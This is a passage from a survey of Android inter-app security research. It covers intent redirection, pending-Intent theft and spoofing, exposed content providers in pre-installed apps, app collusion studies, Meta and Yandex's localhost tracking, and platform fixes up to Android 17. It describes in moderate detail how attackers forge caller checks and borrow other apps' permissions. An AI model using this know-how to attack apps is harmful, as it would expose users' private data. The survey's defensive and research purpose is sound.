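In the Settings example, the attacker triggered an action that the deputy already supported. Intent redirection gives the attacker more choice. An app receives a message containing a second message, or the text to build one, and sends the second message on. Android then treats the forwarding app as the sender. According to Android Developers' *Intent redirection*, the attacker may be able to use the app's internal features or reach its private components, including content providers that the developer never exported.

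Other apps cannot directly call a component that an app has not exported, but the app itself can, and redirection makes it do so on the attacker's behalf. Android Developers advises against forwarding nested Intents, and advises developers who must forward them to check where each one is going. Android 16 added a default protection against redirection.

Microsoft (2026) reported a case of this in EngageSDK, a library that developers add to their apps for messaging and push notifications. The library included an exported activity that built a new Intent from text in an incoming message and sent it under the app's identity. A hostile app on the same phone could use this activity to gain lasting permission to read and change the vulnerable app's private data.

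The developers of these apps had not written the activity and might never have seen it. It appeared only in the final manifest, which the build process creates by merging the app's own manifest with those of its libraries. Adding a library can therefore be enough to cause accidental exposure, the first of Felt and colleagues' causes.

Apps with the library had more than 50 million installations in total, of which cryptocurrency wallets accounted for more than 30 million. Microsoft reported the flaw to the library's maker, EngageLab, in April 2025 and to Google's Android security team in May. On 3 November 2025, EngageLab released a corrected version that prevents other apps from calling the activity. Google added protections to Android for people who already had a vulnerable app, and the vulnerable apps Microsoft detected are no longer on Google Play. Microsoft knew of no attack that used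 the flaw.

### Requests that run under another app's identity

An app can deliberately lend its identity and permissions by creating a pending Intent, a request that keeps them when another app sends it. The request works even if its creator is no longer running, and notifications depend on this. When the user taps a weather warning, the system triggers a pending Intent from the weather app, and the forecast opens.

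If the creator leaves part of the request blank, the holder can fill in the missing part, such as the action to perform, and Android still applies the creator's permissions. *PIAnalyzer* (Groß, Tiwari and Hammer, 2018) describes such a flaw in the Settings app, which in every version of Android 4 gave out a completely empty pending Intent when another app asked to add an account. Because Settings had system privileges, the other app could use this pending Intent to erase the phone. Google fixed the flaw in Android 5.0 by naming the recipient in the request. In February 2018, 17.4% of Android devices were still running a version of Android 4.

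Groß and colleagues also scanned 1,000 randomly selected apps from Google Play. They found that 435 created at least one pending Intent whose request named no recipient. Their tool reported 1,358 insecure uses and rated 70 of them as severe. They checked ten of the reports by hand and found nine to be correct.

That tool treated pending Intents as safe from theft once an app had passed them to the system, but *PITracker* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that apps the user has allowed to read notifications can also obtain the pending Intents inside them. The paper concludes that a pending Intent is vulnerable if three conditions hold: the creator left fields blank, another app can obtain it, and the creator did not mark it as immutable, which would prevent any changes.

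With these conditions, their tool found 2,939 potential threats in 10,000 apps from five third-party app stores and 214 in 1,412 apps that came pre-installed on six phones. Five manufacturers (vivo, OPPO, Xiaomi, Lenovo and Meizu) confirmed 11 exploitable vulnerabilities in the pre-installed apps. The potential threats are only warnings, so their number is a poor guide to how many apps an attacker could really have used. The flaw was familiar to the industry by then. Zhang and colleagues counted 72 entries about pending Intents for 2020 and 2021 in the CVE database, the public register of known vulnerabilities.

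Since Android 12, developers have had to state whether each pending Intent is mutable or immutable. This deals with blank fields, but *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (Khinda, 2026) describes a weakness that it does not fix. Some apps offer services, such as publishing a song or starting a payment, to selected partner apps and need to know which partner is calling. They can check by asking the caller for a pending Intent and looking up which app created it. Android reports the creator correctly, and no app can forge that report.

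Checking which app created a pending Intent does not reveal which app is presenting it. A hostile app with access to notifications can take a pending Intent from a partner app's notification and present it to the service as its own. The service then mistakes the hostile app for the partner and lets it do whatever the partner is allowed to do. Making the pending Intent immutable does not prevent this, because the hostile app does not need to change it.

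Khinda tested this on a Pixel 7 with Android 14, using only mock apps written for the purpose. The service accepted the impostor in all 50 attempts. A second version, which had Android identify the app actually making the call, rejected all 50. These results show that the design is unsound, which follows fairly directly from how pending Intents work. Khinda did not count how many commercial services rely on it and leaves that to future work. At least one prominent app, WhatsApp, used the same lookup for its one-tap login codes. Meta had scheduled that method for retirement in April 2026. Android's documentation already warned developers not to identify callers this way.

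### Pre-installed apps in 2026

Fifteen years after the first studies, manufacturers still ship phones on which any app can use powers it was never given. CERT Polska (2025), Poland's computer emergency response team, published three such flaws in apps preinstalled on inexpensive phones. On phones from Ulefone and Krüger&Matz, any app could trigger a factory reset through an exposed service, much as on the Epic 4G in 2011. The other two flaws were in an app on Krüger&Matz phones that locks other apps behind a PIN. Any app could read the PIN through the locking app's content provider without any permissions. An app that knew the PIN could then make the locking app send any Intent, with system privileges, to a locked app.

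Ulefone fixed the reset flaw in system versions released after December 2024. Krüger&Matz probably fixed it in March 2025 but had not confirmed this to CERT Polska. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-13916* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, records an April 2025 app update for the PIN flaw.

The PIN flaw prompted a much larger survey by Deng, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive APIs*. They noticed that existing tools would probably have missed the flaw. Those tools look for unprotected paths to a list of functions that are always sensitive, such as sending a text. Reading a database row is not on the list, since apps do it constantly and nearly always harmlessly. It becomes sensitive only when the row contains something like a PIN.

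The tool Callix therefore considers the operation together with the data. It traces each path from a content provider's public entry point to a system function and works out what the function would do and to which data. It then collects the checks along the path and judges whether they are sufficient for that operation on that data. A language model makes these judgments from extracts of the code, at an average cost of 12 cents per provider.

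Deng and colleagues took five firmware images, the complete software that a phone ships with, from each of ten brands: Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, realme, Honor, Infinix, Tecno and Motorola. The 50 images contained 20,006 pre-installed apps. After removing duplicates within each brand and apps whose content providers were closed to other apps, the researchers had 1,750 apps to analyze. Callix reported 819 vulnerable paths in 424 content providers, which belonged to 197 apps across all ten brands.

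The researchers picked 492 of these paths at random and tried each on their own phones. They confirmed 468, a precision of 95.1%. If that rate holds for the rest, about 780 of the 819 paths are real. They reported the confirmed paths to the manufacturers, which have so far accepted 278 reports covering 98 content providers. Some of these flaws have patches, and the other reports are still under review.

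The researchers rated 96 paths critical, 177 high, 544 moderate and 2 low in severity. The largest group, 345 paths, lets an app read or change the user's private data through ordinary database operations. Photos, videos and galleries account for 118 paths and text messages for 48. Another 20 paths lead into AI assistants and related features on the phone.

As in 2011, most of the flaws were in components that manufacturers had added. Components outside Android's shared open-source base accounted for 755 of the 819 paths (92.2%). The two surveys can't show whether phones have become safer, because Grace and colleagues tested 13 permissions on eight phones, while Deng and colleagues examined a single type of component. Only 13 of the 468 confirmed paths reached a function on the list used by FirmScope, a leading earlier tool, so most of these flaws were of a kind researchers had hardly looked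 for.

### Checks that a caller could forge

Many of the content providers did have checks. Along the paths it examined, Callix found 10,950 of them, and most were sound. But 2,347, or about a fifth, relied on something that did not establish the caller's authority. The most common were these:

| What the check relied on | Checks | Apps | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller's package name | 1,139 | 300 | An attacker can choose a name that matches |
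| A parameter in the address that the caller used | 439 | 136 | The caller writes the address |
| A value in the caller's request | 200 | 81 | The caller writes the request |
| The Android version that the caller was built for | 142 | 70 | It indicates compatibility, not authority |
| The type of system build on the phone | 105 | 71 | It is the same for every caller |

Android verifies that a package name belongs to the calling app, but developers used the name unsafely. Some accepted any name that began with, or contained, a certain string. Others kept a list of trusted apps, some of which were not on the phone, so a hostile app could take one of the missing names.

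A messaging app on hundreds of millions of phones had a flaw of this sort, which also fits Felt and colleagues' third cause, badly set limits. The app's content provider required a permission to read text messages but none to change them. The code for changing them restricted some fields to "sync adapters", components that keep data up to date with a server, but it accepted any caller that set a parameter identifying itself as one. An app without any permission for text messages could therefore rewrite the messages on the phone.

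A game assistant, also on hundreds of millions of phones, protected its content provider with a permission and a secret string. The permission was at the normal level, so Android granted it to any app that requested it, and anyone could read the string in the assistant's code. Another app could therefore accept the assistant's privacy agreement in the user's place.

The researchers tested Callix on 500 paths, half of them vulnerable, with and without the step that judges whether a developer's check is sufficient. Without that step, the tool tended to accept any check as adequate and missed 109 of the 250 vulnerable paths. With it, the tool missed 20. So roughly a third of the vulnerable paths in that sample had a check that looked protective but wasn't, and a review that only confirms a check exists would pass them.

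Deng and colleagues recommend relying on facts that the caller does not control. Android can report the user ID of the app actually making a call and verify the certificate its developer used to sign it. A provider can also require the permission that matches its data, so that only apps allowed to handle text messages can reach them. One provider without such protection belonged to a manufacturer's AI voice assistant and accepted spoken-style commands from any app that described itself in the right way.

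## How did private data pass between apps without the user's consent?

Apps obtained private data without the user's consent in three ways. First, an app that carelessly accepts requests from any other app can give away data as easily as it can send a text message. Second, two apps can cooperate, with one collecting the data and the other sending it away, so that each looks harmless alone. Third, an app can read data through a channel that the permission system does not guard, such as the location stored in a photo.

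Researchers found exposed data and unguarded channels in apps that people were using. The evidence that apps deliberately cooperated is more mixed. Studies of Intents between apps found many possible data flows but no confirmed collusion, while a study of network traffic found code from two companies sharing data through a file.

### Following data out of an app

Users can lose track of their data even when only one app is involved. Someone who lets an app use their location can't tell from the permission whether the app will send it to a map service or to an advertiser. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes a modified version of Android, first presented in 2010, that records where such data goes.

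TaintDroid attaches a label to data when an app obtains it from a sensitive source, such as the GPS receiver or the address book. The label follows the data through the app's variables, into files and into messages to other apps. If the app calculates something from labeled data, the result gets the label too. When labeled data reaches the network, TaintDroid logs the type of data, the app and the destination. To save time, it normally labels a message between apps as a whole, so a harmless item sent with a private one also counts as private. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 32%, but users would hardly notice the slowdown in ordinary apps.

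In April 2010, the researchers found that 358 of 1,100 popular free apps had access to the internet and to the user's location, camera or microphone. They picked 30 of these at random, used each by hand and compared what it sent with what the user had agreed to. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising or analytics companies without consent. Only two of the 15 showed a license agreement when first opened, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. Seven apps sent the IMEI, a number that permanently identifies the phone, without disclosing this in a license agreement. In all, 20 of the 30 handled private data suspiciously.

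The researchers repeated the test in September 2012 with the 18 apps that were still available and would run. Of the 15 apps that had sent locations to advertising or analytics companies in the 2010 test, seven had left the store and three still sent them. Five apps that had not been caught sending the IMEI without consent in 2010 now did so.

Thirty apps are a small sample, and TaintDroid probably misses deliberate evasion. It tracks data that an app copies directly, but a malicious app can leak the data indirectly, for instance by behaving differently depending on what the data is. TaintDroid also can't track data after it leaves the phone. Still, the leaks it found didn't depend on a flaw in Android's permission checks. The apps that sent locations to advertisers had permission to read them.

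### Databases that any app could read

An app can also leak data without sending it anywhere, by leaving its content provider open. Before Android 4.2, content providers were open to every app on the phone unless the developer closed them. For *Detecting Passive Content Leaks and Pollution in Android Applications* (2013), Zhou and Jiang collected 62,519 free apps in February 2012, 35,047 from Google Play and the rest from ten other stores. Of the 4,994 apps that had content providers, only 1,976 protected them properly.

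That left 3,018 apps with an unprotected provider. The researchers' tool, ContentScope, searched each app's code for a path from the provider's public entry points to the functions that read or change its data. It then worked out a request that would follow that path, and a test app made the request on a real phone. These tests confirmed that 1,279 apps (2.0% of the whole collection) disclosed private data and 871 (1.4%) let other apps change it. Many apps did both, so the total was 1,456, nearly half of the 3,018.

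Text messages were the most commonly exposed data, in 268 apps, followed by contacts in 128 and instant-messaging data in 121. Another 80 apps exposed login details, such as passwords or the tokens that give access to a Facebook or Twitter account. GO SMS Pro, which had more than 10 million downloads, exposed its users' friends and conversations. To give users extra privacy, some apps kept messages from chosen people out of the phone's ordinary messaging app, but stored them where any other app could read them.

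Several of the apps that accepted changes kept lists of phone numbers to block. A hostile app could add numbers to these lists without any dangerous permission, and so stop the user's calls or messages from getting through.

A few apps did check which app was calling. QQ Browser relied on the caller's package name, so Zhou and Jiang gave their test app a name that the browser accepted and got the data. Deng and colleagues later found the same weak check in preinstalled apps. Some developers responded quickly to Zhou and Jiang's reports, and the makers of the Maxthon browser released a corrected version within two weeks, but others never replied.

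Content providers can also share whole files. If a provider does not limit which files a caller may request, the caller can obtain files from the app's private folder. Apps can mishandle the files they receive, too. In 2024, Microsoft reported that popular Android apps, including Xiaomi's file manager and WPS Office, saved incoming files under whatever name the sending app supplied. A malicious app could use this to overwrite the receiving app's private files, including its settings. The developers of both apps fixed the flaw.

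The researchers used their own test apps to obtain or change data in apps that people had installed, so the exposure was real in all these cases. But Zhou and Jiang do not report that any hostile app had taken the data before they did.

### Pairs of apps that might be cooperating

Suppose one app can read the user's contacts but can't use the internet, and another can use the internet but can't read contacts. The first could pass the contacts to the second, which could send them to a server. Researchers call this collusion if the developers planned it. An inspector who examines the apps separately will find little wrong with either.

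*Collusive Data Leak and More* (Bosu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) looked for such leaks in 110,150 apps: 100,206 of the most popular on Google Play and 9,944 known to be malicious. Examining every pair from scratch would have taken far too long, so the study's tool, DIALDroid, examined each app once. It recorded which private data the app might put into an outgoing Intent and what the app might do with data from an incoming one. It then used a database to match senders with receivers according to Android's rules for delivering Intents.

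Among the Google Play apps, DIALDroid found no explicit Intents that passed private data in either of the ways the researchers were looking for. A developer who planned for two apps to cooperate could simply have named the second app in the first, so this is some evidence against widespread collusion. All the flows it reported used implicit Intents:

| What the receiving app could do | Sending apps | Pairs of apps |
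|---|---|---|
| Obtain data it had no permission for, and pass it on | 33 | 16,712 |
| Obtain data it had no permission for, without passing it on | 62 | 1,032,321 |
| Obtain data it already had permission for, and pass it on | 21 | 6,783 |

The number of pairs is huge because an implicit Intent can have many possible recipients. For example, a Muslim prayer-times app put the user's location into the kind of Intent that a share button sends. DIALDroid found 1,540 apps that might accept this Intent and flagged 878 of them, so this one feature produced 878 suspicious pairs. A user who shares a prayer time probably picks the recipient from a menu, in which case only that app receives the location.

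"Passing on" is also a broad term here, because in most of these flows the receiving app only wrote the data to a log or to its own saved settings. When Bosu and colleagues counted only apps that could send the data over the internet or by text message, the 16,712 pairs in the first row fell to 325, and the 6,783 in the last row fell to 19.

Some of the reported flows could not happen. The researchers picked ten pairs of apps at random and read the code. In five, the receiving app had declared that it accepted more types of data than it could process. In one pair, the sender put the phone's identification number into a text field, but the receiver was written to read a file location from that field. Android would deliver the Intent, and the receiver would crash or do nothing. DIALDroid had raised no false alarms on test apps written to check such tools.

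### Why a possible flow is weak evidence of collusion

Simpler methods raise even more false alarms. One method forbids communication between apps with certain combinations of permissions, such as an app that can read contacts and another that can use the internet. Elish, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*, tested such rules on 197 pairs of apps that communicated through explicit Intents, found among 7,251 apps from Google Play. The rules flagged 152 pairs, but in 108 of these the messages neither carried private data nor caused the recipient to do anything sensitive. In one false alarm, a novelty app opened a gallery app to show pictures. The gallery app could access the phone's location and the novelty app could use the internet, but no location data passed between them.

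Elish and colleagues' own method, which tracks the data and considers whether the user started the exchange, flagged 39 of the 197 pairs. None of the 39 involved private data. They were a concern because an unprotected component did something sensitive, such as using the network or a file, when another app called it. The researchers also examined 1,433 malicious apps and found none that communicated with each other in this way.

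Even when data does pass between apps, that doesn't show what the developers intended. Bosu and colleagues found a price-comparison app that could send the user's location to a shopping-advice app from the same company, which had no permission to use it. The developers may have been trying to get around the permission, or a programmer may have included the location in a message without thinking about who would receive it. The code would look the same either way, and the researchers say they could not determine the intent.

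Known examples of collusion between apps were so rare that researchers had to create their own. A survey by Wang and Wu (2018), *Android Inter-App Communication*, describes a system that generated more than 5,000 sets of apps, some of which colluded, for other researchers to test their detectors on. The survey also cites a statistical study in which more than 95% of the possible links between apps had a probability below 1%. Wang and Wu knew of no research that tried to detect collusion through covert channels, which apps use to exchange data outside the system's normal means of communication. Researchers found two such channels in use a year later.

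### Data sent without permission

In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) looked for apps that sent out data they had no permission to read. If an app sent the phone's IMEI to a server without that permission, for example, it must have obtained the number some other way. The researchers ran 88,113 apps from the US Google Play store, in 252,864 versions, on phones that recorded the apps' behavior and network traffic. A program tapped and swiped at random in each version for ten minutes. When the researchers found an app sending such data, they reverse-engineered its code to learn how it got the data, then searched all the other apps for the same code.

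| Data obtained | How the app obtained it | Apps seen sending it without permission | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMEI | A file left by another app | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's own network address | A low-level system call that Android did not guard | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's network address | The phone's list of network devices, or the router itself | 5 | 5 or 355 (the paper gives both) |
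| Precise location | Details stored in the user's photos | 1 | 1 |

In the IMEI cases, apps passed the number to each other through libraries that two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, supplied to other developers. When an app with permission to read the IMEI contained one of these libraries, the library saved the number in a file in the phone's shared storage. The same library in an app without that permission could then read the file. When the researchers replaced the number in the file with an invented one, the apps sent the invented number to the companies' servers.

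One of the apps that sent the IMEI to Baidu was the guide to Disney's Hong Kong theme park, which used Baidu's maps. Disney may not have known about the file, since the code was in Baidu's library. Copies of the library in different apps cooperated with each other, and the apps' developers need not have agreed to anything. Searching for pairs of developers who planned to work together would miss this kind of cooperation.

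In the other three cases, the app needed no partner. Games made with Unity, a widely used game engine, obtained the phone's network address, which companies can use to recognize the phone even after the user resets its advertising ID. A router's address can reveal roughly where the user is, because companies keep databases of router locations. Code from the advertising company OpenX first requested the router's address from Android in the approved way and read the unguarded list only if Android refused, which is hard to see as an accident. The photo app Shutterfly sent locations from users' pictures to its server, but it may only have been processing the pictures.

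The table's count of apps seen sending data is a minimum, because random tapping does not reach every part of an app. Counting every app that contains the code gives a figure closer to a maximum, and most of those apps had permission to get the data properly. Of the 12,408 apps with Unity's code, only 748 lacked the permission needed to get the phone's network address.

Network traffic can also wrongly suggest that an app bypassed the permission system. Seventy apps sent location data without permission to use the phone's location, but most had received the data from advertising services, which had apparently estimated the location from the phone's internet address. Reardon and colleagues could rule out these cases only by tracing where the data came from.

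### Web pages that contacted apps on the same phone

In the largest known case, which researchers disclosed in June 2025, Meta and the Russian technology company Yandex had been linking people's website visits to their identities in Android apps. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) explains how this worked. Programs on the same device can communicate through numbered network ports at an address called localhost, and this traffic never leaves the device. An Android app can listen on such a port with only the internet permission, which is granted automatically, and until October 2025 browsers let web pages connect to one without asking the user.

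Millions of websites include Meta Pixel, a script that reports visits and purchases for advertising. On Android, the script also sent its cookie, an identifier for the browser, to a port where the Facebook or Instagram app was listening. The app forwarded the cookie to Meta, which could then connect the browsing to the user's account. Yandex's script instead contacted a Yandex app to get identifiers for the phone, which the script then sent to Yandex.

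Private browsing, clearing cookies and using a VPN did not stop these connections from linking people's browsing to their identity, because the app on the phone still identified the user. Many sites also did not wait for users to answer their cookie banners. When the researchers revisited the affected sites without touching the banners, Meta's script still used the local connection on more than three quarters of them, and Yandex's on more than four fifths.

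To measure how common the practice was, the researchers visited 100,000 popular websites in April 2025 with a browser that imitated an Android phone. When visited from the United States, 17,368 sites tried to make a local connection by the method Meta was then using, and Meta was responsible for 99.2% of them. Another 1,379 used ordinary web requests, and Yandex was responsible for 95.1% of those. Tests on real phones confirmed that the companies' apps received the messages.

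Yandex had done this since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Yandex's apps waited about three days before listening, long enough to escape most automated tests. Both companies stopped on 3 June 2025, the day of the disclosure. In a repeat crawl that month, the number of US sites using Meta's method fell to 437.

Yandex's version also let any other Android app listen on the same ports and learn which websites the user was visiting, much as a hostile program could take the port that 1Password used on the Mac. Vlummens and colleagues built an app that did this, but they do not report finding one in use.

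### What a permission does not cover

An Android permission controls whether an app may get data from a particular source, such as the GPS receiver or the system's contact list, but it does not protect copies the app makes of that data. If an app copies a text message into its own database, the developer has to protect that copy, and many developers did not. The same applies to a location stored in a photo or an IMEI saved in a shared file.

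Reardon and colleagues point out that a library supplied by another company can use every permission the user has granted to the app containing it. A user who lets a weather app use their location therefore also lets any advertising library in that app use it. Refusing the same permission to a second app offers limited protection if both apps contain the same library, because the library can pass the location from one app to the other or combine data from both on its maker's server.

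TaintDroid's labels stay with the data, so they can reveal transfers that permissions don't show. But a "location" label doesn't show whether the user wanted to share their location. Enck and colleagues had to judge that from what the user had done in the app and what the app had disclosed. The same problem seems to apply to an assistant that copies text from an email into another app, because a user who lets it use both apps may not want that particular text moved between them.

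## Which platform changes reduced these flaws?

Google has tightened Android's rules for communication between apps in most releases since Android 10, and many of the new rules address a specific mistake researchers had found. Apple had less to change, because iOS never had an open system like implicit Intents. Its main change was to add universal links in 2015.

It is harder to tell whether the changes made flaws rarer. No known study counts the same flaw before and after one of these changes. The available evidence is mostly a small 2026 study of Android 17, Google's totals for apps fixed after store warnings, and a few older adoption figures.

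### Rules that depend on an app's target version

Every Android app declares a target version, the release its developer has prepared it for. When a new rule might break existing apps, Google often applies it only to apps that target the new release or a later one. A phone with Android 17 can therefore run one app under the new rules and another under rules from several years ago.

Android can apply older behavior to apps that target older versions of the system. This keeps those apps working, but it can also preserve old flaws. *Scalable Online Vetting of Android Apps for Measuring Declared SDK Versions* (2019) describes a function that Android made safe in version 4.2. An app that targeted an earlier version still got the unsafe behavior, even on a phone with the fix. The other fixes in that study also often required developers to change their apps.

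Some rules depend on the target version of the app they protect, so a careful developer can get the protection by raising that target. Others depend on the target version of the app they restrict, so an attacker can avoid them by declaring an older target. For example, according to Google's *Behavior changes* for apps targeting Android 17, the system checks some queries to the contacts database more strictly when the caller lacks permission to read contacts, but only if the caller targets that version. Android 17 also requires a permission to reach other devices on the local network, but apps with an older target and internet access receive it automatically, according to Google's *Local network permission*.

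Google Play gradually closes this gap by requiring new apps and updates to target a fairly recent Android release. Bayton, a reference site on Android for businesses, expects the requirement to reach Android 17 in mid-2027, although the date is unconfirmed. The requirement does not apply to apps from outside the store.

The table lists the main changes. "Required" means that an app that breaks the rule will fail to install or run into an error.

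| Change | Since | Default or opt-in | Apps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal links | iOS, 2015 | Opt-in | Apps whose developers set them up |
| Limits on opening screens from the background | Android 10 | Default | All, with stricter rules for apps targeting 14, 15 and 17 |
| Limits on seeing other installed apps | Android 11 | Default | Apps targeting 11 or later |
| Web links open in the browser unless the app has set up App Links | Android 12 | Default | All |
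| Explicit export declarations for components with Intent filters | Android 12 | Required | Apps targeting 12 or later |
| Pending Intents declared mutable or immutable | Android 12 | Required | Apps targeting 12 or later |
| Implicit Intents reach only exported components | Android 14 | Default | Apps targeting 14 or later |
| Mutable pending Intents must name a recipient | Android 14 | Required | Apps targeting 14 or later |
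| Safer Intents, which check messages against the recipient's filter | Android 16 | Opt-in | Apps targeting 16 or later that turn it on |
| Protection against Intent redirection | Android 16 | Default, with an opt-out | All |
| Broadcast priorities no longer work across apps | Android 16 | Default | All |
| Protection against other apps' screens in an app's task | Android 17 | Opt-in | Apps targeting 17 or later that turn it on |
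| Block on loopback traffic between work and personal profiles | Android 17 | Default | All |
| Three-hour delay on one-time codes in text messages | Android 17 | Default | Most apps targeting 17 or later |
| Explicit permission for shared files | Android 17 | Recommendation | None yet; Google plans a change in Android 18 |

### Intercepted messages and links

Many of the messages that Chin and colleagues could intercept in 2011 never needed to leave the app that sent them. Android 14 addresses this mistake in apps that target that version. Their implicit Intents reach only exported components, so an implicit Intent can no longer open a private screen in the app that sent it. Google says this prevents malicious apps from intercepting messages meant for an app's internal components.

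The rule probably works mainly by exposing the mistake early. On a developer's test phone, where no other app claims the action, the request fails with an error. The developer can then solve the problem by naming the recipient. Google also lists exporting the component as a remedy, but that would only remove the error. The message would still be open to interception, and other apps could call the component.

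Nothing in this rule helps when the sender really does want another company's app to answer.

Few developers in Liu and colleagues' study had verified their web links, since unverified links worked anyway. Google changed the default in Android 12, which opens web links in the browser unless the app has set up App Links, according to the marketing-software company MoEngage. Developers who want their links to open in the app therefore have a reason to verify them.

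Many more websites had a verification file for iOS, which already refused to open unverified links in apps, than for Android. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the default's effect, but the two platforms also differed in other ways, and no count of verified links from after Android 12 has been found.

Android 16 weakened broadcast theft that relied on a high priority. Android now applies priorities only within a single app's process, so a hostile app can't count on reading an ordered broadcast first, though it can still receive a public one. Google lists the change under core functionality rather than security, so the protection may be a side effect.

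### Forged messages and borrowed permissions

In apps that target Android 12, adding an Intent filter to a component no longer exports it automatically. The developer must state whether each component with a filter is exported. If the declaration is missing, the app won't build with current development tools, and an app built with older tools won't install. Google's *Behavior changes* for Android 12 advises against exporting most of these components, apart from the screen that opens when the user taps the app's icon.

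The requirement stops developers from exposing a component by leaving out the setting, but they can still choose the wrong setting. A library can also add an exported component that the app's developer never sees, as EngageSDK did.

Google later added a similar rule for broadcast receivers that an app registers while it is running. It included the rule in Android 13 but left it disabled for all apps, then required it for apps that target Android 14.

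Google had more trouble enforcing Intent filters. A filter limits which implicit Intents a component receives, but an app that names the component can send it any Intent, even one whose action the filter does not list. Android 13 was meant to stop this for apps that targeted that version. In June 2022, a developer complained on the Google Issue Tracker that Google's own sample app had stopped working, even though its filters seemed correct. Google later turned the rule off, according to a copy of Android's source code kept by the e Foundation. It is unclear whether the complaint contributed to that decision.

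In *Add intent filter matching enforcement for logging*, Wu prepared a second version of the rule for Android 15. It depended on the sender's target version instead of the recipient's, and at that stage it logged mismatches without blocking them.

Android 16 added an option called Safer Intents, which lets receiving apps check incoming messages more strictly. If a developer turns it on, a message from another app must match the receiving component's filter, even if the message names that component. A message with no action matches no filter. Google acknowledges that the feature may at first affect only apps whose developers know about it and turn it on, but plans to make strict matching the default eventually.

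Google introduced the protection against Intent redirection more smoothly. Android 16 applies it to every app, whatever version the app targets, unless the developer opts out. During development, Google monitored which apps might break, but it has not published how many attacks the protection stops or how many developers have opted out.

Android 12 required apps to declare whether a pending Intent is mutable, and Android 14 added a requirement that a mutable one name its recipient. The empty pending Intent that Settings once gave out would cause an error in an app that targets Android 14. The weakness Khinda described remains because it doesn't involve changing the pending Intent.

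### Unexpected screens

Android 10 and later versions generally prevent an app that is not visible from opening a screen over the one the user is looking at. Google gives fake login screens and pop-up ads as reasons for the restriction. Exceptions include the current keyboard and apps the user has allowed to draw over others.

Pending Intents complicated this because an app that could open screens might lend that ability to one that could not. Apps no longer do so by default when sending a pending Intent if they target Android 14, or when creating one if they target Android 15. Android allows the launch if either the creator or the sender has opted in to lending its ability and could open a screen itself at that moment. Android 17 extends the sender's restriction to another method of sending these requests.

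These limits do little against a hostile app that the user has just opened. Android 17 includes a separate protection against task hijacking, in which a hostile screen joins another app's task. It blocks other companies' apps from adding screens to the task, except where the protected app's developer allows it. The protected app must target Android 17 and its developer must explicitly opt in, even though Google describes its direction in Android 17 as "secure-by-default".

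### Private data

Android 11 made it harder for apps to learn which other apps are installed on a phone. That list can reveal personal information and help a hostile app choose which apps to attack. An app that targets Android 11 can detect only some of the others unless its manifest declares which ones it needs to detect. The restriction does not stop a hostile app from registering to handle a link or an action.

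Google planned a much broader change to loopback traffic, the local connections that Meta and Yandex used to link people's browsing to their identities. In February, CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026) noted that the plan appeared in the first beta of Android 17. According to a March preview of Google's documentation, two apps could have connected this way only if both had declared a new permission. Apps targeting older Android versions would have received the permission automatically along with internet access.

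By November, Google's list of changes for apps targeting Android 17 no longer included this permission. The remaining restriction blocks loopback traffic between profiles, such as the separate work and personal areas on an employee's phone. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* describes it as protection for corporate data, and Bayton notes that it doesn't affect traffic within one profile. This rule would therefore still allow a browser and a Facebook app in the same profile to connect.

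The abandoned permission might not have stopped the two companies either, because their developers could have declared it and Android would have granted it at installation. The prompts that browsers introduced in October 2025 address the problem more directly because they let the user refuse.

Android 17 also delays apps' access to one-time login codes. Most apps that target it can't read an ordinary text message containing such a code until three hours after it arrives, even with the user's permission to read messages. By then, the code has probably expired. The phone's default messaging app and companion apps for connected devices are exempt. A hostile app can avoid the delay by targeting an older version of Android, as long as it can still reach users that way.

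Google has so far only given developers advice about shared files. When an app sends a file through Android's ordinary share action, Android automatically lets the recipient read and change it. Google plans to change this in Android 18, so its *Behavior changes* for all apps on Android 17 recommends that developers explicitly grant the access they intend.

Android 17 adds a contact picker that lets a user give an app access to contacts without granting it a permission. If developers adopt it, fewer apps will hold a permission that another app could misuse or keep a copy of the address book that they might expose.

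### Testing Android 17

In *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries*, independent researcher Christan (2026) tested whether components on a Pixel 6a running Android 17 rejected the requests they should reject. The study examined more than 30 packages from Google and Android's open-source project. The attacker was an ordinary app with only the permissions Android grants automatically.

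The study consists of 120 evaluations. For each one, Christan worked out what should happen, using security specifications, Google's documentation, the level of the relevant permission or the checks in neighboring components. Christan then checked what actually happens by running a test app, reading the code, or both. Tests on the phone supported 99 of the evaluations, and the other 21 relied on code alone.

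In 97 evaluations, the result differed from what Christan expected, but many of these are not exploitable flaws. Christan confirmed 54 gaps by testing on the phone, where Android or an app acted on a request it should have blocked. Another 27 differences were documented or deliberate behavior, 7 were found only by reading code, and 5 only crashed a process. Three components lacked a check but showed no harmful effect, and another researcher had discovered one flaw. Enforcement held in the other 23 evaluations.

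| What Christan evaluated | Evaluations | Diverged | Confirmed on the phone | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 27 | 27 | 16 | 0 |
| Content providers | 29 | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| Broadcast receivers | 11 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Services | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Custom link schemes | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform controls | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Components chosen as well defended | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The results in the last three rows were almost inevitable. Android can't verify who owns any custom scheme, so all 18 diverged. Christan did not record platform controls that worked for every app, and included the well-defended components to check that the method could recognize good enforcement.

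In the other rows, enforcement held in 12 of the 43 evaluations of content providers and services, but in none of the 38 evaluations of activities and broadcast receivers. Christan connects this difference to the tools Android gives developers. Every call to a service carries the caller's identity, so the service can check it each time. A content provider can require separate permissions for reading and writing, and Android supplies strict checks for database queries.

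An activity often can't identify the app that opened it. Android 14 added a way to do this, but it works only if the opening app opts in to sharing its identity, which an attacker would have no reason to do, or already shares a user ID with the activity's app.

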